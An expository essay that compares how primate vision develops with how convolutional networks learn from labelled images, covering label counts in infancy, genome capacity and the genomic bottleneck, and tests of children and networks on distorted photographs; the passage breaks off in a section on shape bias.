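# Innate structure and labelled data: what a developing primate brain brings to vision compared with a network trained on millions of images

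## What is being compared: primate vision and networks trained on labelled images

Visual object recognition is the ability to identify objects by sight. Humans and other primates do it quickly and with little apparent effort, and children become good at it while adults name only a small part of what the children see. Computers have done it well since about 2012, at first mainly with convolutional neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units whose connection strengths, or weights, change with training. The best known of these networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Each photograph has a label, a category name that serves as the correct answer.

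The contrast has revived an old argument about how much of vision comes from evolution and how much each animal learns. Researchers now also have a learner, the network, whose starting structure and training images they can choose.

### The task and the ventral stream

*How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) describes variation as the central difficulty in recognising objects, a task that would be easy if each object always cast the same image. The same car can fall on any part of the retina, look large or small, face any way, and stand in sun or shade among different surroundings. Cars also differ from one another. Almost every encounter therefore produces a retinal pattern the animal has never had before, and the visual system has to treat all the car patterns as equivalent without confusing them with those produced by trucks.

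Monkeys can report what a picture shows in about 250 milliseconds, and people in about 350. That time includes making the response, so the visual processing itself probably takes less than 200 milliseconds.

Much of the processing behind primate object recognition happens in the ventral stream, a chain of areas along the back and underside of the brain. Signals pass from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the first visual area of the cortex, V1, then to V2, V4 and finally inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Each area responds roughly 10 milliseconds after the one before it, so about 100 milliseconds after light reaches the eye, activity that differs from image to image has spread through much of IT. V1 neurons respond to edges of a particular orientation at a particular place. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features over a wider field. Most of them respond to many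 different objects, and a category such as "car" is represented by a population of neurons rather than a single one. The human counterpart of monkey IT probably lies in and around lateral occipital cortex.

DiCarlo and colleagues describe the work of the ventral stream geometrically. The firing rate of each of N neurons is one coordinate, so the response to an image is a point in N-dimensional space. All the possible views of one car form a surface in that space. Among retinal neurons, the surfaces for different objects are tangled like crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat boundary can separate them. In IT the surfaces are flatter and further apart, so a simple rule can identify the car by multiplying each neuron's rate by a weight, adding the results, and checking whether the sum exceeds a threshold. A few hundred IT neurons are enough for such a rule to work across moderate changes of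 position and size. The ventral stream puts the retina's information about the car into a form that a weighted sum can use, but it cannot add to that information.

*A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* found that IT responses became tolerant to changes in size and position first, and to rotation and viewpoint later. The one-way chain is also a simplification, because connections run backwards and sideways too. In *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025) credit this recurrent wiring with making recognition robust when objects are partly hidden or the scene is cluttered.

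### How a convolutional network learns from labels

*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) traces convolutional networks back to studies of cat V1. In the mid-twentieth century David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found "simple cells", which respond to a bar of one orientation at one location, and "complex cells", which tolerate small shifts of the bar. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the Neocognitron, a model that alternated layers of the two types. Its weights changed through repeated exposure to unlabelled images. Later networks were trained on labels. A small one learned to read handwritten digits in 1989, and in 2012 an eight-layer network called AlexNet far outperformed its rivals on ImageNet.

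The basic component is a filter, a small grid of weights. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colour channels has 27 of them. At each location the network multiplies the patch of image under the filter by the weights, adds the products and a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero:

a = max(0, Σ wₖxₖ + b)

The network applies the same filter across the whole image, producing a map of where the pattern it detects occurs. A pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map, much as a complex cell receives input from several simple cells. Further layers repeat the procedure on the maps from the layers before them. The last layer has one unit per category, and the network converts the outputs of these units into probabilities.

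Training usually starts from random weights. Suppose the network receives a photograph with the label "dog" and gives "dog" a probability of 0.1. A common measure of error is L = −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct answer; here L is about 2.3, and it would be zero if p were 1. An algorithm called backpropagation works back through the layers and calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter the error. Each weight then takes a small step in the direction that reduces it:

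w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After millions of such steps the network gives useful answers for photographs outside its training set. This is supervised learning. A dog on grass and a dog on a sofa may have few pixels in common, and what pushes the network to treat them alike is the label they share.

A convolutional network has some of the solution built in before it is trained on any labels. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and all locations share the same weights, so the network does not have to learn to detect an edge separately in every corner. A unit connected to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 150,528 weights, compared with the filter's 27, and would learn about only one location. If the dog moves to the left, the maps shift left with it, and pooling absorbs small shifts. Ordinary convolution does not build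 in the same tolerance to changes in size, pose or lighting, which the network must learn mostly from data.

An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner favour some solutions before it has seen the data, and convolution is a strong one. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts it as the kind of innate constraint that evolution would supply in an animal. So even a network that learns everything else from labels starts with some built-in structure. The cortex does not implement convolution exactly, because its neurons adjust their own synapses and cannot copy weights from one another. The same sensitivity at every location therefore has to come from rules of growth, from seeing things in many places, or from both.

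Networks can also learn without labels. Unsupervised learning covers any method that does this by finding regularities in the data. For example, a learner that has seen enough giraffes and elephants can work out that there are two kinds of animal. Self-supervised learning is a branch of unsupervised learning in which the training target comes from the data. The network learns to predict a hidden part of an image or the next frame of a video, or, in contrastive learning, to give similar responses to two altered versions of the same picture.

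### What "innate" can mean

People who disagree about innateness often mean different things by it. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes innate learning machinery from innate content. For vision, four categories are more useful than these two.

Architecture is the layout of connections, such as the sequence of areas from V1 to IT and the small region of the visual field to which each V1 neuron responds.

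A learning rule governs how experience changes those connections. DiCarlo and colleagues suggest that the ventral stream learns to group images seen in quick succession, since these usually come from the same object. An animal born with this rule would know nothing about cars, but it could learn by watching one turn a corner that its front and side views belong together.

A bias in attention changes which images the brain learns from. Zador cites monkeys that were raised without seeing faces but preferred them on first exposure. An infant with that preference will look at faces much more than at ceilings, and a fairly general learning rule might then be enough for it to learn to recognise faces.

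Specific content links a response or knowledge to a particular kind of stimulus. Zador gives the example of mice, which react defensively to a looming shape, perhaps because such shapes are often birds of prey.

These categories overlap. A brain that prefers faces must already respond to them differently from other things, however crudely, so this bias of attention contains a little content. The distinction still matters because a rough preference requires much less innate structure than a finished face recogniser. Zador describes the brain's face circuitry as a scaffold and holds that each individual learns to recognise particular faces.

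"Innate" also combines three claims about a trait's origin: that it is present at birth, that it does not depend on experience, and that genes specify it. A baby tested at three days old has already had three days of visual experience, while other traits may mature months after birth without needing any. Researchers can test the second claim directly by controlling what a young animal sees. The third claim is stronger. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes first open and help to arrange connections further along the visual pathway, so a circuit can develop without light even if genes do not specify its every detail. The human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, and according to Zador it encodes rules for wiring instead. "Innate" is best reserved for traits that develop without depending on visual experience, because rearing experiments can test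 for this.

### Two ways to compare a network with a brain

A network that recognises objects as well as a monkey does may do so in a quite different way, so researchers show both the same images and compare their internal responses. Lindsay adds that the network has to match the brain in ways that nobody built in. Engineers deliberately gave it layers and local filters, so a resemblance in those respects is not evidence that it works like the brain.

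Neural predictivity asks how well the activity of a network's units predicts the activity of neurons. For each neuron, researchers look for the weighted sum of unit activities fₖ that best reproduces its responses to one set of images:

predicted response = b + Σ wₖfₖ(image)

Researchers then keep the weights fixed and test the prediction on new images. The score is usually the share of the explainable variance that the prediction accounts for. Explainable variance is the part of a neuron's response that recurs when the same image appears again.

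The measure became prominent with Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the monkeys viewed 5,760 images of objects from eight categories in varied positions, sizes and poses. Across thousands of candidate networks, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better. The team then selected a network for its performance on a separate set of objects, without using neural data. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. As a control, they tested a hypothetical observer with perfect knowledge of the category labels, which predicted IT significantly less well than the network did, so IT responses contain a good deal of structure besides category.

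Representational similarity analysis compares a brain region with a network without having to match units to neurons. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the method. For each pair of images, researchers compute how dissimilar the two patterns of activity across the brain region are, commonly as 1 minus their correlation. They enter the results in a table, make a second table the same way for the network, and correlate the two. As an invented example, take three photographs that show a dog on grass, a car on grass and a cat on a sofa.

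| Pair | Brain | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| dog and car | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| cat and car | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Network A's dissimilarities are all slightly higher than the brain's, but they rise and fall together, so the correlation is 1. Network B groups the dog with the car, presumably because of the grass, and its correlation with the brain is about −0.71. Real studies use many more images; a hundred images give 4,950 pairs.

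The methods differ mainly in flexibility. Regression can use the units that help and ignore the rest, so a network may score well even if most of its activity looks nothing like the brain's. Standard similarity analysis compares the network's activity without reweighting its units. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that stricter measures were better at distinguishing families of models and regions of human visual cortex. Stricter measures are not always the right choice, however. In *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated responses from a known model and tested which method would distinguish it from a rival. The result depended on how the features gave rise to the responses and on the distance measure.

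High scores have also become easy to get. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched short video clips. In almost all the regions examined, the best models scored at least as high on neural predictivity as brains do when predicting one another. Several of these models differed widely in architecture, training data and objective. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) raises a theoretical concern by showing, in simplified networks that permit exact analysis, that one network's internal activity can predict another's well even when the two compute different functions.

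This seriously limits what the scores can show about innate structure and labels. A network trained on labels could predict responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex well even if monkeys learn from nothing like labels, and an equally good score from a network trained without labels would not show how monkeys do learn. The scores are more informative when two networks differ in only one respect, such as whether they were trained with labels or which images they were trained on.

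### The main positions

The developmental psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Susan Carey are the best-known defenders of core knowledge. They hold that infants start with a few specialised systems for representing things like objects, agents and number. On this view, an infant expects an object to hold together and to keep existing behind a screen, and uses these expectations to learn the rest. As Aw and colleagues summarise it, the case for such strong starting assumptions is that infants' knowledge of objects is early and sophisticated, and that their experience is too noisy to have taught them. Carey gives learning a large role in the concepts that come later. Core knowledge is mainly a theory of what infants take an object to be, and is compatible with different accounts of how a child comes to tell a cup from a jug.

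Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome, which also make later learning fast. Zador agrees that children receive far too few labels to be learning mainly from them, but doubts that a better unsupervised method would make up for the shortage. A colt walks within hours of birth and spiders are born ready to hunt, which leaves little time for learning. If two species reach the same adult ability, the one that needs less practice will have more young that survive to breed, so evolution should favour innate ability where possible. The argument is stronger for walking and hunting than for recognising objects. The closest example is face recognition, much of which Zador attributes to learning.

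Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of neural networks, expect most learning to be unsupervised. Zador quotes LeCun's remark that "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing. The appeal of this view is that a child gets few labels but an enormous amount of unlabelled sensory input, and Zador concedes that no known principle rules out an algorithm that could exploit it. The view is also compatible with innate structure, and LeCun himself helped invent the convolutional network, whose wiring builds in assumptions about images.

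The last position relies on generic learning at scale. Its supporters usually cite "The Bitter Lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods given more computation keep overtaking systems with hand-built knowledge. Applied to children, his argument suggests that a simple learner might need little built-in structure if its experience were rich enough. Aw and colleagues accept the argument where data are abundant, but they think built-in structure is the better design for a child, whose experience is finite. They allow that evolution may have found that structure through its own search.

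Zador argues that natural selection, like learning, extracts regularities from the world, but does so over generations and passes them on through the genome. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire in one training run both what a primate inherits and what it learns. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe this training about as accurately as "supervised learning". If that is right, an unknown share of the million labelled photographs makes up for what the network did not inherit, so the number of photographs does not measure how much worse the network is at learning than a child.

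## How many labels a child could receive, and how much wiring a genome could specify

Zador's case for innate structure rests on two calculations, one about labels and one about the genome. Both are short enough to redo, and doing so narrows the conclusions each supports.

Zador starts with a system that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than 10 million pairs of questions and answers. A child would have to ask a question every second for a year to collect a comparable number of answers, and nobody names most of what a child sees. Children therefore cannot learn to categorise objects mainly from labels. Zador thinks unsupervised learning isn't sufficient either, because many animals function well within a million seconds of birth, which is less than twelve days. Much of what animals perceive and do must then be innate, and the genome has to encode it.

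### Labels in a year of childhood

*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a young child is awake for 4,000 hours a year, or 14.4 million seconds. A common training schedule shows a network each of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs 90 times, for a total of about 115 million labels. A child would have to receive eight labels every waking second to get as many in a year.

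The best measurements of how often adults name things come from recordings made at home. *Analyzing the effect of sibling number on input and output* (Laing and Bergelson, 2024) used monthly hour-long videos of 43 infants in New York State, aged 10 to 17 months. Coders marked every concrete noun that the main caregivers and siblings said to the infant or clearly within the infant's earshot. They found 69,741, or about 200 an hour. In about 60% of cases the object was present and the infant or the caregiver was attending to or touching it, which leaves about 120 namings an hour, or 490,000 in a year.

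That figure is probably generous. A bottle in the infant's hand counted even if the infant was looking elsewhere, and parents may talk more when a camera is running. Infants with two or more older siblings also heard 45% fewer nouns than infants with none. The larger dataset from the same project adds day-long audio recordings. *A Year of Nouns From English-learning Infants’ Daily Lives* (Kalenkovich, Koorathota and colleagues, 2025) reports 358,300 nouns in about 3,000 annotated hours, or roughly 120 an hour, including nouns for absent objects. Coders annotated whole days for the youngest infants but only stretches with a lot of talk for the older ones, so this average could be too high or too low.

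Head cameras give a second estimate. Frank and colleagues analysed 2,441 hours of video from 48 children and counted 697 utterances an hour. They had a commercial AI model compare each utterance with the video frame nearest its midpoint. About 7% of utterances named an object in view, and 10% referred to one, including with phrases such as "look at that!" A check against human raters suggested that the 10% figure should be nearer 16%. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a different automatic measure to an earlier release of the same collection. They found that the words closely matched the view in 12.64% of utterances, with some families near 8% and others near 16%.

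Infants do not always look at the objects in view. Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing Joint Attention*, coded gaze while 39 British mothers and their 12-month-olds played with toys in a laboratory. The mothers named a toy about twice a minute. Of the 634 namings with usable gaze data, 200 overlapped with a period of at least half a second in which mother and infant were both looking at the toy. Some infants will have been looking at the named toy when their mothers were not, so the number of namings that occurred while the infant was looking is somewhat higher. However, infants hear toys named unusually often during toy play, which filled the ten minutes studied.

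| Source | What counts as a label | Per hour | Per 4,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laing and Bergelson | noun for an object that infant or caregiver attends to or touches | 122 | 490,000 |
| Frank and colleagues, upper estimate | utterance that refers to an object in view | 112 | 450,000 |
| Frank and colleagues, lower estimate | utterance that names an object in view | 49 | 200,000 |
| Sander and colleagues | naming while mother and infant both look at the object | 39 | 160,000 |

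The yearly totals are extrapolations, and all these samples are mainly of English-speaking families with more education or money than average. Still, the totals agree to within a factor of about three. An infant hears roughly one usable label every 30 to 90 seconds, and at that rate would need between 235 and 720 years to receive the 115 million labels the network gets.

The gap is much smaller when measured by dataset size (the number of distinct images) rather than sample size (the number of image presentations). ImageNet contains 1.28 million distinct images, and a child would hear that many labels in two and a half to eight years, so a child starting school may well have heard as many labels as ImageNet contains.

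This weakens the argument for schoolchildren, but not much for infants. A child also hears the same cups, shoes and dogs named repeatedly, so it is fairer to compare a child's namings with the network's presentations. Many early namings can hardly work as labels. From parents' reports, Frank and colleagues estimate that one-year-olds recognise few of 40 common object names, despite having heard thousands of hours of speech. A network never has this problem, because its training procedure treats every label as the correct answer from the first image.

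### Seconds, frames and photographs

Comparing seconds of seeing with labelled examples treats each second as roughly one photograph, which is an arbitrary choice. At 30 frames a second, a waking year contains about 430 million frames, nearly four times the network's 115 million presentations. But successive frames are nearly identical, whereas two ImageNet photographs of cups usually show different cups in different kitchens.

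The ratio of object appearances to spoken names depends on the unit used for counting. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants, who were about nine months old on average. For 40 common categories, they counted 46,309 appearances of an object and 678 uses of its name, a ratio of 68 to 1. But they sampled only about one image every five seconds. The camera recorded 30 frames a second, according to *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which uses the same mealtimes, so counting every frame would raise the ratio to about 10,000 to 1. Counting by meal lowers it to about 6 to 1, because on average an object came into view in 45% of meals and its name was used in 7%.

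The right unit for counting visual experience depends on the learner. If a brain gains little from a second look at a stationary cup, counting meals is better than counting frames. If it learns from the way the cup's image changes as the head moves, the frames matter, because they record changes that a collection of photographs lacks. Estimates of children's visual experience based on eye fixations, and of how many years of video a network would need, depend on the same choice of unit.

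Clerkin and Smith also suggest that infants might build up a visual memory of cups over many meals without hearing the word, so that a handful of namings would then be enough to attach the name. When a name came up during a meal, the object also came into view at some point in the same meal 74% of the time. Their counts show that infants have the opportunity to learn this way, but not that they do. If they do, the number of labels has more to do with how children learn words than with how they learn to see.

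### From a shortage of labels to innate structure

A shortage of labels fits equally well with a brain that is good at unsupervised learning and one that needs to learn little. Zador decides between these explanations by looking at other animals. Some of his examples show how quickly abilities appear, such as the squirrel that jumps from tree to tree within months of birth. The burrows of deer mice are better evidence because they separate what an animal inherits from what a parent could have shown it, which speed alone cannot do. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and young mice raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

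This is harder to apply to object recognition in primates. Zador calls humans an outlier because of their long immaturity, and a human infant has tens of millions of seconds to learn to recognise things while adults feed and protect it. According to the same paper, evolution favours learning when the world changes within a lifetime, or when learning leads to better adult performance than an innate solution could. A fruit-eating animal, for example, may inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are.

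Cups and cars are more like the groves, because they are too recent for selection to have prepared anyone for them. Edges, surfaces, moving bodies and faces have been around for much longer. The animal examples therefore give some reason to expect innate machinery for vision, and perhaps innate responses to a few ancient categories, but little reason to expect innate knowledge of most of the things in ImageNet.

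### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. For the brain, Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying where one connection goes means picking one neuron out of 10¹¹:

log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits

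The whole list therefore takes 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, before adding anything about how strong each connection is.

Zador puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of a million. The factor is about 620,000 at two bits per nucleotide, and it exceeds a million only if each nucleotide counts as a single bit. A later paper that Zador co-wrote, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), gives the gap for the human cortex as five to six orders of magnitude.

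Other assumptions shrink the figure further. If each neuron could connect only to 100,000 neighbours, specifying a connection would take about 17 bits instead of 37. *Lost in translation* uses an estimate of one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits in all, which is still about 17,000 times what the genome can hold. The exact figure is uncertain, but on any of these assumptions the genome cannot contain a list of the brain's connections.

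A genome could specify every connection in a small enough brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for each possible connection would need about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, according to Shuvaev and colleagues. The wiring is largely the same from worm to worm within an inbred strain.

A mammal's genome has to rely on rules, which save a great deal of space because each one describes many connections at once. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Growing nerve fibres can also find their targets by the molecules on a cell's surface, and the genome can describe one small circuit that development repeats across the cortex.

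The genome is still large enough to hold a trained vision network. A typical convolutional network that recognises ImageNet's categories well has 25 million weights. Written out in full at 32 bits each, they take up 800 million bits, or 100 megabytes, which is about 13% of the genome's upper limit.

Much of the genome may do nothing useful, however, and *Lost in translation* calls it implausible that every position has a function. If a tenth of the genome is functional, which is within the range of common estimates, that part holds 600 million bits, too few for the network. Storing each weight in 8 bits, which often reduces accuracy only slightly, would shrink the network to 200 million bits, and it would fit. It would still take up a third of the functional genome, which also has to specify the liver, the immune system and the rest of the brain.

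The labels need much less space than the weights. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so all of ImageNet's training labels contain at most 13 million bits, about 2% of the capacity of the genome's functional tenth. A genome therefore has enough capacity to hold everything the labels add to the pictures, but a count of nucleotides can't show whether natural selection could have put that information there.

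### Evolution as an outer loop

Zador describes evolution and learning as two optimisation processes, one nested inside the other. In the inner loop, experience changes an animal's synapses during its lifetime. In the outer loop, selection changes the genome over generations, with the number of offspring as the score. Selection affects synapses only indirectly, by changing the rules by which a brain grows. Each animal then starts learning from the wiring those rules produce.

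A network's single training run has to do the work of both loops, hence the name "supervised evolution". The name describes evolution only loosely, because a label gives the network the right answer for one picture, whereas selection gives one score for an entire life, in which recognising ripe fruit counts along with resisting disease. Evolution compensates with the number of individuals, which Zador puts at quadrillions over hundreds of millions of years. Nobody knows how to convert those lives into photographs, so we cannot use the two-loop account to work out what fraction of ImageNet training stands in for evolution.

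In transfer learning, engineers train a network on one task and use its weights as the starting point for another. This is a little like inheritance, but engineers usually copy all or most of the weights, whereas a parent passes on only what fits in the genome. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and proposes that it might be an advantage. A small genome has no room for the incidental details of particular experiences, so it should favour generic rules that work in many situations. The similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex may be an example.

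Zador adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could presumably have been larger if that had helped. This argument would be more persuasive if there were reason to think the lungfish's extra DNA carries usable information about wiring.

### Passing a network through the bottleneck

Shuvaev and colleagues built the two loops into a simulation. A large network performs the task, and a much smaller "genomic" network generates its weights. Each unit i in the large network has a binary code bᵢ, a rough stand-in for the molecules on a neuron's surface. The small network g takes the codes of two units and gives the strength of the connection between them:

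wᵢⱼ = g(bᵢ, bⱼ)

Running g on every pair of connected units fills in the whole table of weights. g has far fewer parameters than the table has entries, so it cannot store each weight separately and has to capture regularities among them.

The first task was to recognise handwritten digits. The large network had 784 inputs, one for each pixel, 800 hidden units and 10 outputs, totalling 636,010 parameters. The team used three small networks, one for each of the two weight tables and one for the constants added at the hidden units. These networks and ten uncompressed constants had 1,973 parameters in total, a 322-fold compression.

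Training alternated between the loops. The large network first learned from 10,000 labelled digits. The small networks then learned to reproduce its new weights, and the weights they generated became the large network's next starting point. The team repeated this 500 times. They describe the aim as minimising

J = E₀ + γH

where E₀ is the error of the generated network before it has had any training of its own, H is the size of the "genome", and γ sets how heavily size counts. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error.

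The generated network classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training. A network with random weights starts at 10%, which is chance, and reaches about 98% after some 20 passes through the training images. The generated network still scored 79% when the genome had only 613 parameters, a 1,038-fold compression. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the ability depended on which connection had which strength. The shuffled network still learned much faster than usual, which suggests that a suitable overall spread of weights is also worth inheriting.

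The second task used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. The large network was convolutional, with nine layers and about 1.4 million weights. After 92-fold compression it scored 76% before training, compared with 89% for a fully trained network. If the same ratio held for the network of 25 million weights, its genome would need only about 9 million bits. This extrapolation is a guess, but Shuvaev and colleagues also report excellent compression on ImageNet.

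In the CIFAR-10 simulation, the generated network started at a higher level than a randomly initialised network, but then improved no faster than the random network did after reaching that level. This was unexpected, because Zador had argued that structured wiring at birth is what lets animals learn so fast. A good starting point evidently doesn't always bring fast learning, and a primate infant, which starts out fairly helpless and learns a great deal, would seem to need fast learning more.

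Shuvaev and colleagues also modelled why selection would reward a head start. The probability p that an animal is still alive falls with each mistake it makes:

p(t+1) = p(t)[1 − α(1 − c(t))]

where c is the proportion of correct responses and α is how dangerous errors are. With α at 0.1, an animal that is right 94% of the time has a 99.4% chance of surviving the next step, and one that guesses among ten options has a 91% chance. Over several dozen generations, animals with high innate performance replace those that have to learn everything. The authors point out that the model does not explain the long helplessness of young mammals. A parent who keeps the infant safe in effect makes α very small, and the advantage of being right at birth then largely disappears.

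The simulation does not show how an ability could arise without labels, because the generated network's initial ability comes from earlier generations' training on labelled images in the outer loop. For the digits, 500 rounds of 10,000 images make 5 million labelled presentations, about four times what ordinary training takes. The procedure also copies learned weights back into the genome, which animals cannot do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that natural selection can reach a similar result by favouring individuals that acquire a useful skill with less and less learning.

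The compression does not depend on labels. In a simple shooting game where the network learned from its score, the team compressed the weights about 3,500-fold with almost no loss of initial performance. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the idea to networks with recurrent connections. On two tasks, networks with generated weights did as well as directly trained ones, and the generated weights were far more compressible.

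### Why capacity does not settle content

A limit on how much the genome can hold does not show what it holds, which is an obvious objection to this whole line of argument. A black-and-white template of a face on a grid of 20 by 20 squares takes 400 bits, a fifteen-millionth of the genome's upper limit. The genome has room for such a template, but that is not evidence that primates inherit anything like it.

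The simulations by Shuvaev and colleagues count against the idea that a bottleneck favours generic rules. They expected a genome that had evolved on digits to help with recognising clothing in images of the same format. Instead, the network it generated learned the clothes somewhat more slowly than one with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. Even a 322-fold compression had left room for content that was useful only for digits. They suspect that recognising digits was too simple a task to require general visual features.

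Results on the more complex photographs were mixed. The team used genomes evolved on CIFAR-10 to initialise networks that then learned to read house numbers. When the genomes generated all nine layers, the new network learned in about one pass through the data instead of 20, as fast as if the team had copied every weight. When the network inherited only the first layer, it reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes if the genome generated that layer, compared with 4.8 if the weights were copied. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. So the early layers had captured features useful for many kinds of image, while the late layers had captured the CIFAR-10 categories. Shuvaev and colleagues see a parallel in animals, whose early visual stages are similar across species and whose later stages are more specialised.

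A genome could also store no visual content and instead specify a way of learning. *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021) applies the bottleneck to the rules by which experience changes connections. Zador makes the same point, perhaps unintentionally, with an example of a short rule that can specify a large network: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. The instruction takes a few lines, but carrying it out takes an enormous amount of practice. A genome could hold either an equivalent instruction for vision, which would leave nearly everything to experience, or instructions for generating a finished object recogniser, which would leave very little, so we cannot tell from the calculation which is closer to what a primate inherits.

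## Young children and networks tested on the same pictures

Testing children and networks on the same pictures can show how well a child sees, which counting labels and nucleotides cannot. It is also a way to examine the role of experience. If people recognise objects in poor viewing conditions because they have seen so many images, young children should be much worse at it than adults. If the ability depends more on how the brain uses what it sees, children should have it early.

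### Distorted photographs at ages four to fifteen

Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15 from schools in Bern, along with nine adults. Participants saw each photograph for 300 milliseconds, followed immediately by a mask, a patch of visual noise that limits further processing. They then pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bicycle, a bear or an oven, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. To keep the children interested, the experimenters presented the task as training for a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide.

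Short exposures make the comparison fairer because they give the brain little time to use its recurrent connections, which a standard convolutional network lacks. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* treats human processing as still mostly one-way at 200 milliseconds. The children had somewhat longer, so recurrent processing may have helped them.

One group of participants saw greyscale photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turned 0, 10, 20 or 35% of the pixels black or white. Another group saw pictures with eidolon distortions, which jumble a picture locally so that its outlines seem to dissolve. The team tested five networks on the same pictures. VGG-19 and ResNeXt were trained on ImageNet, BiT-M on 14 million images, SWSL on 940 million and SWAG on 3.6 billion. SWSL and SWAG learned mostly from weak labels, such as the hashtags people attach to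 their own photographs.

| Percentage correct | No noise | 20% noise | 35% noise | Strongest eidolon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 4–6 | 71 | 58 | 31 | 29 |
| Ages 7–9 | 91 | 66 | 45 | 43 |
| Ages 13–15 | 94 | 73 | 51 | 53 |
| Adults | 96 | 72 | 53 | 55 |
| VGG-19 | 98 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| ResNeXt | 99 | 29 | 8 | 26 |
| BiT-M | 99 | 79 | 59 | 18 |
| SWSL | 100 | 71 | 48 | 18 |
| SWAG | 100 | 96 | 76 | 23 |

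In heavy noise, the youngest children did far better than the networks trained on ImageNet. The paper's confidence intervals are about half as wide as its own formula gives, but the corrected intervals, roughly 25–36% for the children and 2–13% for ResNeXt, still do not overlap. But with 10% noise, ResNeXt scored 70% and the youngest children 56%, and on the strongest eidolons their scores were too close to tell apart.

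More training data helped the networks with noise, where SWAG scored well above the adults. It did not help with the strongest eidolons, where SWAG scored slightly lower than ResNeXt despite training on nearly 3,000 times as many images. Huber and colleagues say that modern networks match human robustness, which is true of the average across distortions but not of every distortion.

The youngest children also made many mistakes on undistorted pictures, mainly in certain categories. They were nearly as good as adults with aeroplanes, but recognised 36% of clocks, compared with 97% for adults. To separate robustness from knowledge of the categories, the team divided each group's accuracy on distorted pictures by its accuracy on undistorted ones. With 20% noise, the youngest children kept 82% of their accuracy and adults kept 75%. With 35% noise, the children kept 43%, adults 55% and ResNeXt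 8%. With the strongest eidolons, the children kept 38%, adults 55% and ResNeXt 27%.

Huber and colleagues call the youngest children's relative robustness essentially adult-like. That slightly overstates it for the hardest pictures, though the children are much closer to adults than to ResNeXt. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* cites earlier studies in which recognition amid clutter, noise or abstraction became adult-like only at age ten or later. These findings can both be true if children have most of the ability by age five and develop the rest slowly. The samples in Huber's study are small, with three adults in each experiment and 11 to 21 children in the youngest group. Huber's team used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies, which gives people a slight advantage over networks.

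### Shape, texture and shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and rely on different things in the picture. In a third experiment, 52 other children and three adults saw images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. Either answer counted as correct, and the score was the share of correct answers that followed shape:

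shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

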